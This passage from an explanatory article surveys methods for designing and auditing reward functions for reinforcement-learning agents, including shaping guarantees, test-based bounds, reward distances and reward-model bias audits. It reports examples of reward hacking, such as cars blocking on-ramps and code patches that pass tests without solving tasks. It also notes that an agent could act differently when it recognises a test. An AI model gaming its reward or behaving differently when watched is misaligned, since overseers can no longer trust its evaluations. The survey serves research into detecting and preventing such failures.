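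Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other reward that depends only on the agent's transitions is guaranteed to be safe to add. Other rewards can be harmless in a particular environment, but proving this requires facts about that environment.

The cancellation can fail when an episode ends. If the robot's shift stops after two steps, the leftover term is 0.81 × 3 = 2.43 in the kitchen and 0.81 × 1 = 0.81 at the dock, so the robot gets 1.62 more for finishing in the kitchen than at the dock. Designers usually fix this by setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode. Bahrpeyma warns that a learned potential will not necessarily meet this condition, so the designer has to impose it.

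### What the restriction costs

The theorem compares policies but does not predict which one the agent will learn. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows how shaping affects learning in the simplest case, a Q-learning agent that keeps its estimates in a table. An agent with shaping makes the same updates as an agent without shaping that has Φ added to its initial estimates. With the usual ways of choosing actions, the two agents also behave identically. For such agents, searching over potentials is therefore equivalent to searching for better initial estimates.

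A first guess can matter a great deal to an agent with little time, but the benefit is uncertain. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based shaping only marginally sped up learning for a simulated humanoid robot, but made training less sensitive to the size of the shaping terms than ordinary shaping did. Bahrpeyma cites experiments in which adding a constant to the potential changed how well neural networks learned, although in theory the constant doesn't affect which policy is best.

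The restriction also excludes rewards that help a limited agent by changing its goal, such as the novelty reward for the nearly blind bird. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011) proved that in many planners a reward function can reproduce the effect of any estimate of the final state's value, but such estimates cannot reproduce the effect of every reward function. A designer who allows only shaping gets the guarantee but loses that extra freedom.

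Finally, the theorem says that shaping preserves the policies that are optimal under the task's reward, even if that reward is flawed. If it counts half-full cans taken from people's desks, the best policy still takes them, whichever potential is used. Shaping removes the selection gap for an optimal agent only if the task's reward ranks policies in the same order as the outer objective, and it does not change the specification gap.

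### Potentials that change during training

An outer loop may revise the potential while the agent learns. Bahrpeyma restates a theorem of Devlin and Kudenko that allows this if the reward for a step is

$$F_k = \gamma \Phi_{k+1}(s') - \Phi_k(s),$$

where $k$ counts the steps. The agent arrives in a state and leaves it under the same version of the potential, so the terms still cancel. The update can come from a person, a model or an outer search, provided that the potentials stay bounded and the agent's reward uses the right version at each step.

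This is easy to get wrong because many agents store past steps and learn from them again later. If the search raises the corridor's potential from 2 to 5, and the program recalculates the stored rewards for arriving but not those for leaving, each entry to the corridor earns an extra 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 that nothing cancels. That is more than the plain bonus of 2 that made going back and forth the best routine. Recalculating both terms with the current potential restores the cancellation, but the agent's learning target then changes with every revision, and the theorem does not cover how well the agent learns while its target changes.

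If the potential depends on the learner, for example on its value estimates, the result applies only to an enlarged problem whose state includes those quantities. Bahrpeyma stresses that this does not imply that the optimal policies stay the same in the original environment. A meta-gradient search that computes potentials from the agent's internal state would need its own proof.

### Paying back an intrinsic reward

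Most intrinsic rewards depend on more than the current state. In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) keep such rewards from changing which policy is best. They let the agent collect the rewards as usual, then deduct them all at the last step of the episode, adjusting for discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9, a bonus of 0.05 at the first of ten steps requires a deduction of 0.05/0.9⁹, or about 0.129, at the last. Discounted back to the first step, the deduction equals the bonus, so the two cancel.

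The proof requires that the reward at each step not depend on the agent's later actions. Most novelty and curiosity rewards meet this condition, but rewards for "empowerment", which measure how much influence the agent's future actions could have, generally do not.

Forbes and colleagues also prove that the deductions can come earlier, as long as each bonus is deducted exactly once and never before the agent receives it. They tested several deduction schedules in a grid world where an agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The bonus was α/$n$ for the $n$th visit to a state. With α at 0.02 and a discount factor of 0.995, waiting one step for a second visit earns a bonus of 0.01, while delaying an otherwise immediate goal by a step reduces the goal's discounted reward by 0.005. Without deductions, the bonus can therefore give the agent a reason to delay reaching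 the goal.

The table gives average episode lengths at the end of training in this setting. For the last column, the program first subtracted the average bonus so that the rewards centred on zero.

| Bonus | As given | Average subtracted first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 634.8 | – |
| Plain bonus, no deduction | 60.5 | – |
| Deducted at the end | 635.9 | 51.8 |
| Deducted 10 steps later | 37.6 | 37.1 |
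| Deducted 1 step later | 634.5 | 36.3 |

All the rewards with deductions have the same guarantee, but agents trained with two of them almost never reached the goal. The plain bonus, which has no guarantee, did far better than those two. One likely reason the end deduction failed is that reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent receives the whole deduction just as it succeeds. Forbes and colleagues expected agents to learn at first that states near the end of an episode are bad. The proof implies that an optimal agent would not make this mistake, but these agents never became optimal.

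The best safe versions reached the goal in about 37 steps, compared with about 60 for the plain bonus. A search could try many bonuses and deduction schedules, use the outer objective to reject those that fail to train, and still keep the guarantee for optimal agents.

A later method, from *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), drops the condition about future actions. It corrects the bonus at each step using the agent's own estimates of task reward and intrinsic reward. Bahrpeyma reports that the method kept the benefit of intrinsic rewards on the hard exploration game Montezuma's Revenge, where agents trained with earlier corrections did no better than agents without shaping. The method's guarantee assumes that training settles on stable policies, which nobody can check in advance.

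### Rewards for what an agent has learned

In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) object that deducting a bonus for information at the end of an episode makes little sense, because what the agent learned remains useful in the next episode. They treat learning as a decision problem, called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP). Its state includes everything the agent has observed, and a "policy" for it is a complete learning algorithm. The best such algorithm earns the most reward on average while learning in environments drawn from a known distribution. This criterion matches Singh and colleagues' outer objective when fitness is the total reward over a lifetime.

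The potential φ can depend on the whole history $h_t$, in which case the shaping reward is γφ(h_t) − φ(h_{t−1}). Lidayan and colleagues prove that this form is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that the best learning algorithm under the shaped reward is also best under the original one. In this result, the designer adds the shaping reward as a hint to the objective of the outer loop that searches for a learning algorithm, and the agent never observes it.

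They tested this on a game of ten pulls with two levers, which pay out 10% and 90% of the time. The hint was how many times the agent had pulled whichever lever paid out first. When the outer loop used this number as a plain reward, it settled on agents that kept pulling that lever even if it was the worse one. When it used the number as a potential, it found good agents sooner than without a hint and still converged to the best strategy.

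A weaker theorem applies to an ordinary agent that learns one policy. If the potential is bounded and never decreases during training, then for any margin ε there is a point in training after which every policy that is optimal under the shaped reward is within ε of optimal for the task. This is because the potential must eventually almost stop rising, and then it can no longer give one policy much advantage over another. The designer cannot tell from the theorem when that point comes.

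The can robot's bonus for rooms it has not visited recently doesn't meet these conditions, because the robot can earn it repeatedly. A potential equal to the number of different rooms the robot has entered would meet them, because it can only rise and cannot exceed the total number of rooms.

Lidayan and colleagues compared three hints in Mountain Car, the task in which an underpowered car has to build up speed by rocking between two slopes.

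- A plain reward for distance from the bottom of the valley produced agents that avoided the goal to keep collecting the reward.
- Using that distance as an ordinary potential removed the incentive but didn't help the agents learn.
- A potential based on the greatest distance reached so far in training helped them reach the goal sooner without the hack.

The second and third hints use nearly the same information, so the choice of potential can determine whether a safe reward is useful at all. An outer search could choose the potential.

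### Bounds from fresh environments

If the search was free to choose any reward, the designer can still test the result on environments that the search never used. Suppose each test gives a score between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, implies that with probability at least 1 − δ the average over $n$ independent tests differs from the true average by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

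With 1,000 tests and δ at 0.05, this margin is about 0.043. Calculating it requires no knowledge of how the reward works or why the search chose that reward.

The formula covers one candidate fixed before the tests. To cover $K$ candidates at once, the designer divides δ by $K$, which gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 200 candidates the margin is about 0.067. This margin accounts for the winner's curse, so it still holds if the designer picks the best scorer. If the designer instead uses fresh environments to test only the winner of an earlier search, the narrower margin applies and the designer needs only 1/200 as many tests.

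In an evolutionary search, earlier scores determine which candidates are tried next. If the search keeps using the same test environments, $K$ therefore has to include every candidate it could have tried. But the margin grows very slowly with $K$. Ten weights with ten possible values each give ten billion possible lists, and the margin is still only about 0.116. This assumes that the random seed is fixed, so that each list leads to one particular trained agent, and that training uses separate environments.

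If a claim is about the reward rather than one robot, $n$ is the number of robots trained from scratch with new seeds. With ten training runs, the margin is 0.43, no matter how many offices each robot visits. Reducing it to 0.043 takes 1,000 training runs, about as many as the whole evolutionary search for the can robot's reward used.

Rare failures call for a different formula. If an agent fails with probability $p$, the probability of no failures in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to δ gives an upper bound on the failure rate,

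$$p \le 1 - \delta^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

After 1,000 runs without a failure, the designer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. That may be good enough for collecting cans, but a fleet of 1,000 such robots could have about three failures each time they all run. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure.

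These bounds hold for any agent and any reward, but only if the conditions in use resemble those in testing. Suppose 5% of real offices are of a kind the tests never included. The robot could fail in all of them, which would raise the bound on its failure rate from 0.3% to about 5.3%. If the designer doesn't know how common such offices are, there is no bound.

The result also no longer applies if the learner changes, because the tests measured what one learning algorithm did with the reward. For example, the bound for robots that train for two hours does not apply to robots that train for two hundred hours, even in the same offices.

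An agent that can tell when it is being tested is harder to evaluate. If a robot behaves differently when it recognises the simulator, its test runs are not a sample of how it behaves in a real office. More tests of the same kind give a more precise estimate of its behaviour in the simulator, but not of its behaviour in the office. Making the simulator more realistic helps only to the extent that the robot can no longer tell the difference, which is difficult to verify.

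### Staying close to a known policy

A designer who already has an acceptable policy can limit how far training departs from it. *Correlated Proxies* turns this idea into a bound. Call the acceptable policy the reference policy, and let $r$ be the correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. For any new policy π that never does anything the reference policy never does,

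$$G \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde{G} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

$G$ is the improvement of π over the reference policy in true reward, and $\tilde{G}$ is its improvement in proxy reward. Each is measured in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under the reference policy. The χ² divergence measures how much the visits of π differ from those of the reference policy. If π visits only half of the situations that the reference policy visits, with the same relative frequencies, χ² is 1. If it visits only a fifth of them, χ² is 4.

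Suppose $r$ is 0.9 and the new policy improves the proxy reward by 0.8 standard deviations. If the χ² divergence is 1, the true reward improves by at least 0.40. If it is 4, the lower bound is −0.08, so the new policy could be slightly worse than the reference policy. Training can therefore maximise the proxy minus a penalty for divergence, and stop relying on the proxy where the bound falls below zero.

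The paper tested such penalties in simulators where an unrestricted agent hacks its reward. In the traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed, and self-driving cars raised it by blocking the motorway's on-ramps. The table gives true rewards (in thousands for traffic and glucose), and higher is better.

| Policy | Traffic | Glucose control | Pandemic control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 |
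| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | −29.57 |
| Proxy, penalty on differences in actions | −1.29 | −74.8 | −12.29 |
| Proxy, penalty on differences in visits | −1.15 | −47.6 | −11.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | −2.65 |

The penalty in the third row compares the actions that the two policies choose in each state, much like the usual penalty for language models. It is not enough for glucose control, where giving slightly less insulin each time eventually leads to very different blood sugar levels. The paper proves that almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee a lower bound on true reward. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent.

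These figures use the best penalty strength in each case, which the researchers chose by looking at the true reward. A designer who cannot measure the true reward would need another way to choose the strength. The theorem suggests a value, but that value depends on $r$, which also involves the true reward.

One advantage of an outer search is that the designer can run the reference policy and measure how well the selected reward correlates with the outer objective, if that objective is a sum of rewards over steps, like a can count. To measure the correlation with the intended goal, the designer would need human judgements of a sample of steps.

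The bound may guarantee little for searched rewards, because they may correlate only weakly with the objective. The improvement $\tilde{G}$ cannot exceed the square root of χ², so when $r$ is 0.2, the bound is above zero only if the new policy achieves at least 98% of the largest proxy gain possible at that divergence. Searching over rewards is also most useful where no existing policy does well, as in the robot-hand tasks where agents rewarded only for success almost always failed. Staying close to one of those agents would guarantee very little.

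### Tests that can reject every candidate

An ordinary search always returns a winner, even if every candidate is unsafe. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, propose algorithms that may return nothing. They call them Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user defines a function $g$ that is above zero when a solution is unacceptable, and the algorithm $a$, given data $D$, must satisfy

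$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The probability covers the whole procedure, including the choice of a solution. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the approach to language models and describes the usual design, which would work as follows for the can robot.

1. The designer chooses a measure of harm and a limit, for example that the robot takes a can off someone's desk in at most 5% of weeks.
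2. The designer sets aside 1,000 simulated weeks that the search never uses.
3. The search runs as usual and returns its best robot.
4. The program tests that robot on the reserved weeks and calculates an upper bound on the harm that holds with 95% confidence. If the bound is within the limit, the program returns the robot. Otherwise it reports "No Solution Found".

Suppose the robot takes a can off a desk in 20 of the 1,000 weeks, or 2%. The one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality adds 3.9 percentage points, so the bound is 5.9% and the program rejects the robot. An exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes gives a bound of about 2.9%, so the robot passes. Using the looser bound is safe, but it can make the program reject good robots.

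Thomas and colleagues tested a Seldonian algorithm on simulated treatment of type 1 diabetes. It started from an existing insulin policy and looked for a better one that would not make dangerously low blood sugar more common. A standard algorithm often made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward function penalised it. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials. It kept the existing policy when it had too little data, and could find safe improvements with three to six months of data.

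That comparison is relevant to reward searches because they can cancel a penalty for harm. Collecting more cans can't make up for failing a separate test for harm, just as better lane-keeping can't make up for a self-driving car failing a separate hazard test.

The guarantee holds for one attempt, but a developer who gets "No Solution Found" will want to adjust the search and try again. If 20 unsafe robots each have a 5% chance of passing a fresh test, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The developer can keep that chance to at most 5% by planning for 20 attempts and allowing each an error probability of 0.25%, but this makes each test harder to pass. Using the same reserved weeks to guide the next search would turn them into training data.

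Some of the practical algorithms also use approximate statistics. In one example, an algorithm predicts students' grades while limiting the difference in average error between men and women, and Thomas and colleagues describe its confidence level as approximately 95%. They state that their framework does not address harmful behaviour that the user never considered. For example, a robot could pass the test for taking cans off desks and still throw away people's thermos flasks if nobody had thought to measure that.

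## What can be learned by examining the reward itself?

A reward function assigns values even to situations that no agent reached in testing, so examining it may reveal flaws that test scores would not. The function is easy to analyse if it is a short formula, but very hard if it is a neural network with billions of weights.

### Reading formulas and code

Suppose the search for the can robot's reward ends with this program:

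```python
def reward(cans_added, new_room, bump_force):
    r = 0.3 * cans_added + 0.05 * new_room
    return r - 0.1 * min(bump_force, 1.0)
```

`cans_added` comes from a sensor in the bin and is 0 or 1 at each step. `new_room` is 1 when the robot enters a room it has not visited for 100 steps, and 0 otherwise. `bump_force` comes from the bumper and is never negative.

A reader can establish a good deal without running anything.

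- The reward per step is always between −0.1 and 0.35.
- A can always raises the reward and a collision never does. But the penalty for a collision stops growing at 0.1, so a violent crash that gets the robot one more can still leaves it 0.2 better off.
- None of the inputs depends on where a can came from, so a half-full can from someone's desk earns the same 0.3 as litter.
- Tampering with the bin's sensor would pay. With a discount factor of 0.9, triggering the sensor at every step is worth 3 in total, while binning a real can every ten steps is worth about 0.18.

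The program doesn't show whether the robot can reach the sensor, or whether training would lead it to try. It also doesn't show how a strong optimiser would balance visiting rooms against collecting cans. In a building with 20 rooms, the room bonus is worth at most 1 per 100 steps, about as much as three cans. Whether touring the rooms earns more than looking for litter depends on the layout, the amount of litter and the robot's speed. To find out, the reader would have to model the building and solve the robot's planning problem.

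Longer programs can have flaws that are harder to spot. Sapora and colleagues print a reward program that GRACE generated for setting a timer on an Android phone. The program reads a text description of the screen and gives a reward of 100 when the displayed time matches the requested one, even if the timer has not started, which a comment in the code documents. It also counts a phrase such as "5 minutes 0 seconds" anywhere on the screen as a match, whether or not the timer is open. An agent asked for a five-minute timer could therefore get the full 100 by typing those words into a note. GRACE's rewards separated the phone examples perfectly, but the negative examples came from other apps, such as the calculator, where this phrase presumably never appeared.

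Little is known about how reliably people or models notice such flaws. No study seems to have planted flaws in reward code and counted how many its readers found. The nearest evidence comes from training language models to program, where the reward is itself a program, a set of tests that the model's change to the code (a patch) must pass. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked language models to write patches that pass the tests without solving the problem, and ran each one to check that it behaved differently from the correct patch. Claude Sonnet 4 found such patches for 22.4% of 49 tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them for 57.8% of the same tasks, averaged over three runs. An audit that finds no flaw may therefore only show that the auditor was too weak, and a stronger agent might still find one.

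Rajan also had a language model judge whether new tests would block the wrong patches. Rajan could check 61 of its "yes" answers by running the code, and 30 of them were wrong. Running a reward on awkward cases is therefore safer than relying on a model's reading of it. Models also have trouble recognising reward hacking in an agent's behaviour. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), the best model tested, GPT-5.2, detected 63% of the hacks in a set of coding transcripts, though newer models may do better.

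### What a checker can and cannot decide

No program can correctly determine, for every reward function, whether it could ever reward something harmful. Suppose a reward function runs some other program P in the background, one step each time the robot acts, and rewards taking cans off desks once P has finished. Whether it ever rewards this depends on whether P finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide whether any given program finishes. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every non-trivial question about what programs compute. The theorem also applies to learned systems that can run arbitrary programs, such as an agent with unlimited memory that writes and executes its own code.

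The usual reply is that these theorems rule out a single method for all programs, but not proofs about a particular program or a restricted class. Bounding the can robot's reward took only simple arithmetic, because the program has no loops and its inputs have known ranges. In a known environment with finitely many states and actions, standard methods can compute the best policy for any table of rewards. An algorithm can also decide whether a bound holds on the output of a common type of neural network of fixed size, although the time this takes can grow exponentially with the number of units.

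This reply is especially useful for an outer search, because the designer chooses which rewards the search may propose. If these are only short formulas over known signals, as in DERL, a program can check the bounds of every candidate. But the search then can't find rewards that need memory or perception, and the designer still can't predict from the bounds what a strong optimiser will do.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

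A designer who already trusts some reward function can measure how far the selected reward is from it. Subtracting one from the other would be misleading, because doubling a reward or adding potential-based shaping changes the numbers but not the best policies. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduces the EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which removes these differences before comparing the rewards.

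1. To remove shaping, let $m(x)$ be the average reward for a move from state $x$ when the action and the next state are drawn at random, and let $\bar m$ be the average of $m$ over random states. Then replace the reward $R$ for going from state $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ with
$$R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\, \bar m.$$
Any potential in $R$ cancels out of this expression.
2. To remove differences of scale, compute the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen sample of transitions.
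3. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

Suppose the can robot is either at its dock or in the kitchen, and γ is 0.9. Reward A gives 1 for every step that ends in the kitchen. Reward B adds shaping to A, with a potential of 2 in the kitchen and 0 at the dock. Reward C gives 1 only for moving from the dock to the kitchen.

| Move | A | B | C | A and B, adjusted | C, adjusted |
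|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dock to dock | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.275 |
| Dock to kitchen | 1 | 2.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.275 |
| Kitchen to dock | 0 | −2 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.225 |
| Kitchen to kitchen | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.225 |

A and B look different but have a distance of 0. The distance between A and C is 0.67, close to the distance of 0.71 between two uncorrelated rewards. This makes sense because C would lead the robot to shuttle between the two rooms and A would lead it to stay in the kitchen.

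Gleave and colleagues prove that an agent that is optimal for reward $R_B$ has a regret under reward $R_A$ of at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\|R_A\|_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A, R_B).$$

$\|R_A\|_2$ measures the overall size of the reward. $K$ is the largest factor by which the optimal policy for either reward makes any transition more common, at any time step, than it is in the sample. The bound is loose. Even if $K$ is 1, its lowest possible value, and $\|R_A\|_2$ is also 1, the bound is 160 times the distance when γ is 0.9. If returns range from 0 to 10, the bound is then informative only for distances below about 0.06.

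$K$ matters because a sample may not include the transitions that a trained agent will seek out. To show this, Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward for a maze except that it is higher near one out-of-the-way spot than at the goal. The table compares Mirage with three rewards learned from data. A higher return is better.

| Reward | Distance, random moves | Distance, random and expert moves | Return, same maze | Return, wall moved |
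|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to true rewards | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The distance predicted the results well for the learned rewards, even after the wall moved. With only random moves in the sample, Mirage appeared to be the best of the four imperfect rewards, although agents trained on it did worst. Adding expert moves revealed the problem because the mixed sample included many more visits to the region behind the wall.

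In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) found two further weaknesses in EPIC. The size of a reward can be very large even when all policies earn nearly the same return, so the EPIC distance can be small even when most of the return at stake is lost. EPIC can also give a positive distance between rewards that rank all policies identically. One example is the pair of rewards for the robot's cart ride, in which one gives 1 for arriving in either room and the other gives 11 for the kitchen and −9 for the laboratory.

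STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) removes this difference too. It first replaces each reward with

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\left[R(s,a,S') - V^{\pi}(s) + \gamma V^{\pi}(S')\right],$$

where $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from $s$ under any fixed policy π, such as moving at random. The average over next states $S'$ makes the two cart rewards identical. STARC then divides each adjusted reward by its size and measures the distance $d$ between the results. Skalse and colleagues prove that if reward 2 ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

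$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U \cdot \left(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\right) \cdot d(R_1, R_2)$$

for some constant $U$. They also prove a matching lower bound, so a small distance is both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret. In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC.

A drawback of STARC is that it depends on how the environment works. The cart rewards have a distance of 0 when the cart goes to each room half the time, but a nonzero distance in a new building where it always goes to the laboratory. STARC is also hard to estimate in large environments. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward and a shaped version of it, although the true distance is 0. The estimates still ranked the rewards correctly, but they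 were too inaccurate to certify that two rewards are close.

Both distances need a reference reward, but designers often use a search because they cannot write a reward that captures the intended goal. An outer objective that is a sum over steps, like a can count, can serve as the reference, but because of the selection gap, a large distance from the can count would not show that anything had gone wrong. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods, because agreement is some evidence that they are right. But rewards found by searches with the same outer objective could also agree because they share its errors.

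*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) replaces the reference reward with a person's judgements. Its Trajectory Alignment Coefficient compares how the person and the reward rank the same recorded runs. Four runs of the can robot make six pairs, so if the reward reverses one pair and there are no ties, the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. In the paper's study, 11 practitioners chose between reward functions for the grid world with hunger and thirst. Their success rate at picking rewards that train good agents was 41% higher when they had the coefficient than when they had only the reward functions to read.

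The study was small, but it suggests that even experts find it hard to judge a reward by reading it. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) found a similar benefit when people tuned rewards for a simulated moon lander. The coefficient covers only the runs that people have ranked, so it can detect a reward that favours taking cans off desks only if some of those runs include that behaviour.

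### Testing alignment with a few questions

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) study how a person could check an agent's values with as few questions as possible. Their main proof assumes that the agent is rational, meaning it always chooses an action that is optimal for its own reward. It also assumes that the agent's reward and the person's are weighted sums of the same known features, and that the person gets true answers.

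Suppose the person values each piece of litter binned at 1 and each can taken off a desk at −3. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the robot's weights for the same two features. Each choice between a best action and a worse one constrains those weights.

- The robot must prefer binning litter to doing nothing, so $w_1 > 0$.
- It must prefer leaving a desk can alone to taking it, so $w_2 < 0$.
- If it could bin two pieces of litter only by also taking one desk can, it must prefer doing nothing, so $2w_1 + w_2 < 0$.

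The condition $w_2 < 0$ follows from the other two, so checking those two is enough. Weights of 0.3 and −0.7 pass, but weights of 0.3 and −0.5 fail despite having the right signs. If the conditions cover every such choice in the environment and the robot's reward passes, then every policy that is optimal for the robot's reward is also optimal for the person's.

In a simulated driving task, Brown and colleagues built tests from a simulated person's preferences. The best tests classified every reward correctly, one of them with only six questions. A pilot with real people's preferences reached 72% accuracy. Brown and colleagues also prove that two specially built environments are enough to verify approximate alignment in all environments with the same states and the same human reward. This requires a tester who can build any environment and see the agent's complete optimal policy in it. If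 the tester can only observe actions, exact verification is impossible, because the agent might act differently the next time it is in the same state.

A designer can answer these questions by examining the selected reward directly, without trusting the trained robot's answers. However, passing this test shows only that an optimal agent would be aligned. A novelty reward may also fail the test even if it helps a robot with a short planning horizon. The test is most useful for a designer who wants to know whether a reward would remain safe with a much stronger agent.

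### Looking inside neural rewards

A reward function that is a neural network has no short list of terms to read. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, an early attempt to interpret one, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a network to predict the reward in a grid world where the goal is in one of two corners and reaching it gives a reward of 1. They then measured which pixels most affected the network's output and tested their guesses with handmade images.

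The network had learned to output about 1 whenever no goal was visible. This worked in training because the agent covers the goal on reaching it. When Michaud and colleagues removed the goal from the image, the output stayed close to 1. When they showed two goals, it was close to 0 even though the agent had just reached one of them. Yet agents trained on this reward in a world with two goals did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. A flaw in the reward may therefore be harmless in one environment. This one would become serious if the world contained an object that deletes all the goals, because the reward would lead the agent to it.

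A designer can avoid some of this work by using a decision tree, which people can read, instead of a network. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) notes that readable forms like this can reduce performance.

Most recent audits examine the reward models used to train language models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five high-quality reward models and still found biases related to length, flattery and overconfidence. They also identified new biases related to the style of particular models and the order of answers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) used reward models to score every token in the vocabulary as a response to a prompt, to find the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Models built on Llama differed systematically in their values from those built on Gemma, and differences remained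 when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the data. An outer search that scored its agents with such a model would select for the same biases.

Other work tries to find the biases automatically and correct them. *RewardExplainer* (2026) identified six possible reward-hacking mechanisms from 50 pairs of responses, including preferences for redundant detail and prestigious-sounding language. *BiasReducer* (2026) detects which superficial features influence a reward model and edits only the model's final layer. Its main version raised scores on three benchmarks by an average of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points across five reward models.

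A correction may fail even when benchmark scores improve. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty for long answers. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident, and the model became less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, training left confidence and accuracy unchanged. The reward model apparently also gave confident answers higher scores, and training exploited this once length no longer raised the reward.

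Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of audit answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction to a reward from one that moves the bias elsewhere or makes the answers worse. This holds even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer, because training can lead to answers that are rare in the audit set. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed had the evidence needed to rule out these failures. They recommend optimising against the corrected reward, then measuring correctness and several possible biases in the resulting answers.

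*Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) proposes maintaining a reward separately from any agent. Automated auditors would search the reward for flaws and a person would approve each repair, so that developers could reuse the repaired reward for new agents. The paper presents no experiments. If Lamparth and colleagues' result carries over to longer tasks, auditing the repaired reward on stored examples would not be enough, and developers would have to train a new agent after each repair and examine its behaviour.

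## Is this an inner alignment problem or an outer one?

The search scored rewards by the can count, but the reward it selected for the can robot includes a room bonus and so differs from that count. Whether this is an inner or outer alignment failure depends on what we consider the trained system to be, and researchers use the terms in both ways.

### One gap, two labels

Byrnes (2022), in *The technical alignment problem*, traces the two uses of "inner" and "outer" alignment to two ideas of how someone might build an AI that works like a human brain. In one, a search like evolution finds everything from scratch, including the learner's reward. Hubinger and colleagues coined the terms for this case. In the other, people write the learning algorithm and the reward function, and the learner forms its own goals from experience. Byrnes uses the same terms for this case and warns readers not to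 confuse the two uses.

The question can be read in two ways, called here the package reading and the agent reading. On the package reading, the search produces a robot and its reward together. Outer alignment is then the match between the intended goal and the outer objective, and any later mismatch is an inner alignment failure. On the agent reading, the reward is already in place when training starts. Outer alignment is then the match between the intended goal and that reward, and inner alignment is the match between the reward and the learned goal.

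Suppose the can robot moves to a new building and does three things that its designers don't want.

| What the robot does | Why | Gap | Package reading | Agent reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes half-full cans off desks | The can count includes them | Specification | Outer | Outer |
| Tours rooms instead of looking for cans | The selected reward pays for new rooms | Selection | Inner | Outer |
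| Collects thermos flasks | Training offices had no flasks to tell apart from cans | Learning | Inner | Inner |

Touring rooms has a different label on each reading, but the cause is the same, and so is the obvious repair, which is to reduce the room bonus and train again. The labels matter more when a developer claims to have solved outer alignment. That claim covers the room bonus on the agent reading, but on the package reading the developer may have checked only the can count.

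The package reading uses the original definition slightly loosely. Hubinger and colleagues were concerned with mesa-optimisation, in which a model ends up running a search of its own because this helps with some other task. They set aside meta-optimisation, in which the task itself is to produce a good optimiser, such as a better-tuned form of gradient descent. Searching for a reward that makes a learner perform well is close to meta-optimisation.

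Even so, their formula for the relationship between the two objectives fits a reward search well:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big), \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big).$$

In the original, θ stands for the parameters of a model that picks the best policy for its own objective. If θ instead stands for the parameters of a reward function, $O_{\text{base}}$ is the outer objective, $O_{\text{mesa}}$ is the return under the selected reward, and the formula describes an outer search whose agents learn perfectly. In both cases, the outer level evaluates the inner objective only by the policy it leads to.

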